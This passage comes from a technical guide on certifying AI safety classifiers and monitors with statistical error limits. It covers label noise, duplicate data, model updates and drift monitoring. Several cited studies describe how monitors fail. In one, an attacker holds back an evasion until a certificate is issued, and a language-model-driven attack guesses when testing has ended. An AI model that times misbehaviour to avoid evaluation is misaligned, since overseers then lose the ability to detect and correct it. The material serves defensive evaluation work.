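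In their experiments, the abstention rate under two 5% limits varied widely between datasets. On data from motor currents, their best method abstained on 1.7% of test cases, compared with 28.3% for an earlier method. The rates were 43.3% and 59.7% on simulated telescope data, and 44.8% and 56.1% on recordings of vowels. The average errors were close to 5% but sometimes above it, such as one of 5.5% on the vowels. A system trained this way still needs a separate calibration set and the usual tests before an operator can claim that it meets the limits.

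### A better score

The remaining remedy is to change the classifier so that its curve enters the rectangle. Adjusting an existing classifier's scores doesn't achieve this. Hu divided each general-purpose model's log-odds by a constant fitted to data, which made its probability estimates 2.8 to 6 times more accurate. This didn't change the order of the scores, so the achievable pairs of error rates stayed the same.

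Further training can move the curve. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones. A version trained to reason before deciding flagged 17% and missed 21%. On the bell-curve scale, the distance between the centres rose from 0.4 to 1.8 standard deviations, which is about half the distance that limits of 5% and 2% require.

*CRC-Screen* shows how many false alarms a guaranteed miss rate can cause when the score is poor, and how many a better score can prevent. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with lists of known hazards. The study held out one family of toxin-producing animals at a time, such as cone snails or pit vipers, so the comparison list contained nothing from the family being tested. It then used conformal risk control to keep the average miss rate within 5%, plus an allowance for the difference between calibration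 and test data. With 51 to 58 hazards for calibration, that rule allows one miss among them. Sequence similarity gave some hazards scores as low as those of harmless proteins, so the threshold had to fall below the scores of all the harmless proteins too. As a result, the screen flagged every harmless test order in all ten families.

Two other scores use the written description of each protein. One averages the ratings from a panel of five language models after dropping the highest and lowest. The other measures how closely the description resembles those of known toxins. Under the same rule, the panel alone flagged 1.75% of harmless orders on average, and text similarity alone flagged 6.85%. Combined, the two scores flagged no harmless orders and missed no hazards. Adding sequence similarity raised false alarms to 0.5%, because it contributed mostly noise for an unfamiliar protein family.

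These results overstate how easy real screening would be. The toxin labels come from the same database as the descriptions, and a customer with something to hide could write a misleading description. The largest family had only 29 hazards in its test set, and zero misses among 29 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Because the held-out family differs from the calibration data, the bound on the average miss rate, including the allowance, was between 24% and 49%.

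A better score also doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to prove a very low miss rate. *CRC-Screen* reports that the lowest limit it could certify with its calibration sets was about 1.8%, before the allowance for different families. Certifying a limit of 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration hazards, even for a guarantee that holds only on average. At the same limit, the guarantee in the running example, with a failure probability of 0.1, would take 2,302 hazards with no misses.

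## Checking a certificate before and after deployment

An operator may have to judge someone else's certificate, such as a vendor's claim that a threshold of 0.50 keeps misses within 5% and false alarms within 2%. To accept it, the operator needs enough information to repeat the tests. The table lists that information for the threshold certified earlier using repair (b). The population and labelling details are invented.

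| Item | In the running example | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Population and unit | Single English messages to one service in March, sampled at random within each class | The limits apply only to inputs like these |
| Labels | Two trained readers, and a third where they disagreed | Wrong labels distort both counts |
| Counts in each class | 8 misses among 300 unsafe examples, 33 flags among 3,000 safe ones | Percentages alone hide the sample size |
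| Candidate thresholds | Multiples of 0.05 from 0 to 1 | Any search needs a valid procedure |
| Test order and levels | Misses from 0 upwards at 0.05, then one false-alarm test at 0.05 | The proof depends on both |
| P-values | Exact binomial, 0.034 and under 0.001 | The operator can recompute them from the counts |
| Limits and failure probability | 5%, 2% and δ = 0.1 | A looser δ makes any limit easier to certify |
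| Choices made in advance | Classifier version, grid, order, levels, limits and δ, in a dated record | Choices made after seeing the counts can void the guarantee |
| Earlier attempts | None on this calibration set | Unreported failures hide a multiple-testing problem |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes a similar list for monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations, and stresses the unit that an alarm disrupts, such as a message or a whole conversation. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of safe messages, and a safe conversation contains ten messages. If the errors are independent, 18% of safe conversations draw at least one flag. If they are not, the share can be anywhere from 2% to 20%. A false-alarm limit certified for messages therefore doesn't carry over to conversations.

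Gao's results also show why a certificate needs limits on both misses and false alarms. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, one monitor ranked unsafe behaviour well above safe behaviour, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few for even a 10% false-alarm limit at δ = 0.05, which needs 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao recorded this as an abstention; reporting it as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

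Gogulapati distinguishes three numbers that vendors may be tempted to merge: the limit, the upper bound computed from the calibration data, and the error rate observed on a test set. Only the upper bound can be used to certify that a classifier meets the limit. A test-set error of 2% may come from only 50 examples, which is too few to establish that the true error rate is below a 5% limit.

### Reused calibration data

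The guarantee can fail if someone chose the thresholds or their order by looking at the examples used in the tests. One sign of this is a candidate such as 0.4637 on a grid that otherwise has steps of 0.05. Another is a sequence that starts exactly at the first threshold that passes. A threshold from the umbrella algorithm is a legitimate exception.

Fixing the threshold rule in advance is necessary for a guarantee but not sufficient. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a text-similarity filter for AI agents, using a threshold rule fixed before data collection. The rule allows at most three alerts among 192 legitimate calibration replies, which keeps the false-alarm rate on those replies below 2%. But a filter with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would raise three or fewer alerts with probability 0.46, which is the p-value in the exact test. At δ = 0.1, that test would allow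 no alerts.

Repeated recalibration is harder to spot, because each certificate may look sound by itself. A team that certifies ten bad versions on ten fresh calibration sets, each with a one-in-ten chance of passing, would issue at least one wrong certificate 65% of the time. Using the same set ten times makes the results overlap, but if developers study the missed examples and train the next version to catch them, the set becomes training data, which is a worse problem. The operator should ask how old the set is and how many versions the team has tested on it. For four planned releases that never learn from the set, the team can divide δ by four. It then runs each release's two sequences at 0.0125, which allows six misses instead of eight.

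Gogulapati's certificates at several sample sizes do not count as several confirmations, because the calibration sets of 250 and 500 images are the first part of the set of 1,000. Gogulapati warns that these sets are not independent replications.

### Near-duplicate examples

The binomial test treats every example as independent. Suppose the 300 unsafe examples are really 60 attacks, each in five near-identical versions that always fall on the same side of the threshold. If the test allows nine misses, the classifier can miss only one attack, because missing two would produce ten misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% then passes 19% of the time instead of 6.5%, and 19% is almost twice the stated failure probability.

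Signs of this fault include examples made from templates, paraphrases by a language model, and public collections with items copied from one another. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared the first 150 characters of prompts in one public jailbreak collection with 76 prompts in another, and dropped 18 matches whose dates conflicted. Such checks can find copies only in the text they cover. In the study of model updates described below, the researchers removed training conversations whose opening prompt appeared in their evaluation data, but later found 763 evaluation items in other turns of the remaining conversations.

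*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a formula for the effective sample size. It measures how similar two jailbreaks are by the share of their building blocks that they have in common, ignoring any block that all of them use. With equal weights, the effective size is n² divided by the sum of the similarities over all pairs, counting each example's similarity to itself as 1. For groups of five with a similarity of ρ within groups and zero between them, this gives

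n_eff = 300 / (1 + 4ρ),

which is 100 at ρ = 0.5 and 60 at ρ = 1. Putting n_eff into the binomial test gives only a rough correction. The exact test remains valid if the operator picks one example at random from each group, provided that the groups are independent draws from the population of interest.

### Wrong labels

Label errors are common enough to matter when the limit is 5%. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% in ten widely used test sets, and attributes rates above 20% to faulty guidelines rather than careless annotators. *SafeLens* (2026) shows mislabeled examples from a video safety data set, including unverified medical claims marked safe and a clip marked as sexual that had no sexual content.

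The direction of the damage depends on which examples are wrong. Let m₀ be the share of examples labelled unsafe that really are unsafe. If the mislabelled ones score like ordinary safe inputs, the miss rate on the labelled data is

m₀M + (1 − m₀)(1 − F).

With m₀ = 0.97, a true miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the labelled miss rate is 4.9%. The certificate stays valid because the labelled rate overstates the true one, but this good classifier would pass the test for one fixed threshold only 7% of the time instead of 92%. The false-alarm test is even more sensitive to labelling errors. If 1% of the examples labelled safe are really unsafe, a true false-alarm rate of 1% is measured as 2%.

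Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adapt the umbrella algorithm to recover the lost power. Let m₁ be the share of examples labelled safe that are really unsafe. For misses, the labelled rate exceeds the true one by

D(t) = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (share flagged among labelled-unsafe − share flagged among labelled-safe).

Both shares come from the imperfect labels, so the operator can estimate D without any clean data. The algorithm sets aside some examples for this estimate. For each candidate threshold, it computes an upper confidence bound on the labelled error and subtracts the estimated D. It then picks the least cautious threshold whose result is within the limit. With perfect labels, D is zero and the algorithm reduces to the original.

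Yao and colleagues compared the original and adjusted algorithms on 4,601 emails after flipping labels so that 5% of each labelled class was wrong. They limited the share of genuine emails marked as spam to 10%, with δ = 0.1, and used 1,000 random splits. With random forests, the original algorithm never exceeded the limit but let through 15.2% of spam. The adjusted algorithm exceeded the limit in 8% of splits and let through 12.0% of spam.

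The adjustment is safe only if the assumed noise is no greater than the real noise. Yao and colleagues simulated data in which 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, but set the algorithm to assume 7%. The error then exceeded the limit in 13.6% of runs with 200 examples per class and 46.2% of runs with 2,000, against a target of 10%. Unbiased estimates of the noise were not good enough either, because they are too high about half the time. The guarantee also includes error terms that vanish only as the samples grow.

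All this assumes that labelling errors are random within a class. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models them as depending on the item, the annotator and the context, and such errors can make a certificate unsafe. Suppose annotators mistake a subtle tenth of all unsafe inputs for safe ones, and the classifier misses 40% of that tenth but 2% of the rest. The labelled data show a miss rate of 2%, while the true rate is 5.8%. Rechecking only the counted misses would not reveal this, because the subtle attacks are labelled safe. A certificate is suspect for the same reason if only the errors that counted against the classifier were rechecked. With 300 unsafe examples, it is better to have a second reader check all of them, along with a random sample of the safe ones, without seeing the classifier's scores.

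### Repeated random splits

An operator with access to the labelled data can test the procedure by repetition. Each round splits the data at random, runs the procedure on one part and measures the certified threshold's miss and false alarm rates on the other. If the procedure works, the share of rounds in which either rate exceeds its limit should not exceed δ by more than sampling error. With δ = 0.1 and 100 independent rounds, a working procedure would produce 16 or more failures at most 4% of the time. Rounds drawn from one pool share examples and so are not independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger. Rounds that certify no threshold do not count as failures but should still be reported. The joint test is conservative, so a failure rate far below δ does not indicate a problem.

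The average error across splits cannot replace this count, because single splits can exceed the target even when the average meets it. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports results for 20 splits at a nominal 5% false-alarm target, each with 200 examples for calibration and 800 for testing. The mean false-alarm rate was 4.84%, but single splits ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. The standard deviation was 1.82 points, close to the roughly 1.7 points that sampling error alone would produce.

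A small test set can make a threshold that meets its limit appear to fail. If the limit is 5%, a threshold with a true miss rate of 4.5% will exceed it on 300 test examples over a quarter of the time. Yao and colleagues therefore kept 80% of their emails for evaluation, and they note that the observed failure rate is still approximate because the test set and the number of repetitions are both finite. An operator with only 300 unsafe examples has too few for such a split. They can instead treat the pool as an artificial population, draw full-size calibration sets from it with replacement, and check each certified threshold against the pool's own error rates. Those rates are exact for the artificial population, so they contain no test noise.

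Either version can expose a coding error or an invalid search, but not a fault that affects every part of the pool equally, such as wrong labels, unrepresentative sampling or a classifier trained on the pool. The code also can't repeat a choice that a person made by looking at the results. Both versions miss near-duplicates, because a random split puts copies of the same attack on both sides. If the source of each example is recorded, the operator can rerun the check with examples from the same source kept together, and more failures in the second run would suggest that those examples are dependent. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* also keeps related examples together when calculating its error margins, by resampling 24 request templates instead of 192 individual replies.

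### Changes in traffic

After deployment, a change only in the share of unsafe inputs affects precision and workload but not the certified miss and false-alarm rates. If that share rose from 0.1% to 0.5% in the service with 100,000 inputs a day, a classifier at its certified limits on both rates would flag about 2,465 inputs a day instead of 2,093, and its precision would rise from 4.5% to 19%. The operator would not need a new certificate, though it might need more reviewers.

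New kinds of input, such as new attacks or harmless messages after a launch in another country, can push the miss rate or the false-alarm rate above its limit. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

Without labels, an operator can watch for changes in the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a reference sample. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change began and raised none on a matching stream without a change. However, the changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts, while the reference was benign. An alarm may therefore have reflected only a different mix of harmful and benign prompts, which would leave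 the certificate valid. On varied production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

The certified system also includes operating settings, such as the token limit. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens for both thinking and returning a safety score, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that assigns a default score to an empty reply would hide this failure.

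A simple check on false alarms needs no labels. Every false alarm is a flagged input, so F can't exceed the flagged share of all traffic divided by the share that is safe. If the system flags 1.5% of inputs and at most 1% are unsafe, the false-alarm rate is at most 1.52%, apart from sampling error. Misses can't be checked this way, because finding them requires reading the inputs that passed.

### Updates to the underlying model

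Some guardrails are probes, small linear classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a developer replaces the model but keeps the probe and its threshold. They used 16 updates between public models and tested two of them on a second data set, for 18 cases. In each case, they set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then applied the same threshold to the new one. They averaged the results over 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts and five versions of each probe.

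In the first phase, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second phase, for which Shire and Kim chose updates by a preregistered rule, it at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The cause of this difference is unclear because the phases also differed in the kind of update and the prompt format. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. The fall of more than half came from an update between two instruction-tuned Mistral versions, where the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

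The area under the ROC curve, a standard quality measure, showed almost none of this. It is the chance that a random unsafe input scores above a random safe one, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any case. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking, and so the area, stays the same while inputs cross the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim also examined other layers of the models in the first phase. There, a rule based on the area caught 1.9% of the damaging changes, while counting flags on stored benign prompts caught 93.6%.

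Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in the first phase, with no new labels. This doesn't certify the false-alarm rate, because the reset allows ten flags among the 1,000 prompts, while the exact test for a 1% limit at δ = 0.1 allows five. The miss rate is also unknown until someone runs labelled unsafe examples through the new model. Deliberate improvements to the model need the same retest. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a fine-tuned safety classifier that caught 6.3 points more attacks than its base version but also blocked more harmless inputs.

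The stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, those ten used up the 1% allowance. The threshold rose above every benign prompt, and the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful ones. Replacing the stored prompts with live traffic is also risky. One repair kept the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled scores. A change in prevalence doesn't harm a fixed threshold, but this one moved with the traffic, and when the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection in the first phase fell to between 20% and 32%.

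The models had at most nine billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger systems is unknown. Because the remedy takes little effort, an operator should apply it anyway by keeping the calibration inputs as well as their scores and rerunning both tests after every update.

### Attackers who wait

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who leaves a system alone during testing and interferes once it has its certificate. Until then, all the evidence looks exactly as it would without an attacker. Suppose an unattacked system earns its certificate with probability at least 1 − γ and then runs for H trials without inspection. If harmful events occur at rate p normally and v under attack, the attacker can cause an expected excess of at least

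H(v − p)(1 − γ).

The number of test examples and the strictness of the test affect this only by changing the chance of certification. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out a rate one percentage point above a 45% reference would take about 22,900 trials on average, and the formula would still apply afterwards.

Singh checked the effect in AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. All 48 test histories received a certificate. The agent then committed 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the attack active, and none in 191 tasks without it. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only noisy hints about whether testing had ended. Its average estimate of the probability that testing was over was 0.07 during testing and 0.74 afterwards.

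Singh's theorem concerns agents, but the argument also applies to a classifier when an attacker holds back a working evasion until calibration is complete. If the certified classifier normally misses 3% of attacks and the evasion succeeds 40% of the time, 1,000 attempts with the evasion produce about 370 more misses than 1,000 ordinary attacks would. The certificate was correct for the attacks in the calibration set, but the evasion wasn't among them. Only continued observation or control over what the attacker can do limits the damage.

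### Retesting as labels arrive

Continued monitoring requires a test that the operator can check after every new label. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an ordinary test on a rolling window raised a false alarm on 75% of streams without drift in one data set and 67% in another. An anytime-valid test, which limits the total chance of ever raising a false alarm to a stated level, stayed within its limit. A language model that supplies the labels can also drift, so *Who Drifted* tests it separately on a stream of anchor items.

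The operator can reverse the betting construction used earlier for certification to detect a rise in the miss rate. Suppose the operator tests whether the miss rate is still at most 5% by betting that it has risen to 10%. Each miss multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each caught attack multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. If the stake starts at 1 and the alarm is raised when it reaches 10, the chance of the alarm ever being false is at most 10%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) approximates the delay by dividing the logarithm of the alarm level by the average growth in the log of the stake per observation. The delay is about 110 unsafe examples if the true miss rate is 10%, and about 24 if it is 20%. At 7% the stake shrinks on average, so this bet would probably never detect the change.

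Singh's monitor avoids that weakness by averaging bets on many rates. With K misses among t unsafe inputs, a reference rate p₀ and H rates r₁, …, r_H spaced evenly between p₀ and 1, the stake is

W = (1/H) Σ (rⱼ/p₀)^K × ((1 − rⱼ)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K).

If the operator permanently withdraws the threshold at the first alarm, Singh's bound limits the number of excess misses whatever the attacker does. Over 1,000 labelled unsafe inputs, with p₀ = 5% and a false-alarm probability of 10%, the limit is about 85 misses beyond the 50 expected. In live trials against an attacker who could see the stake, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks. The agents completed only about half the tasks, so part of the drop came from stopping early.

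The labels have to come from a random sample that includes inputs the classifier passed, because flagged inputs contain no misses. Unsafe inputs are rare, so the sample needs many labels. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) reduces the number by choosing which inputs to label as they arrive, while keeping the guarantee valid throughout. An operator may also want to move the threshold as the calibration set grows. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines the guarantee this requires, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence meets the limit.

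### Saving labels with a second model

A stronger model can label far more examples than people can, but treating its labels as true could invalidate the certificate. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use human labels to correct for the model's mistakes. Their estimate of the error rate has two parts:

The estimate of the average loss starts with the average loss on the unlabelled examples, calculated using the model's labels. It then adds a correction equal to the average true loss minus the average loss by the model's labels, both calculated on the human-labelled examples.

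The second part cancels the model's bias on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. Einbinder and colleagues turn this estimate into an upper confidence bound, which can replace the p-value in a fixed-order search. On image classification, the method made calibration less conservative and less variable when the model's labels were reasonably accurate.

Its benefit depends on how often the model misjudges the loss. At an error rate of 5%, the true loss has a variance of 0.0475 per example. If the model misjudges the loss on 1% of examples, and unlabelled examples are plentiful, the variance per human label drops to about 0.01, so 300 labels give roughly the same precision as 1,400 would without the model. If it misjudges 5%, there is no gain.

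Miss rates are harder, because nobody knows which unlabelled inputs are unsafe. The operator can use the loss that Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues define over all examples, but it has the same dilution that made their test weak for a rare class. Farzaneh and Simeone combine the same correction with the betting tests described earlier.
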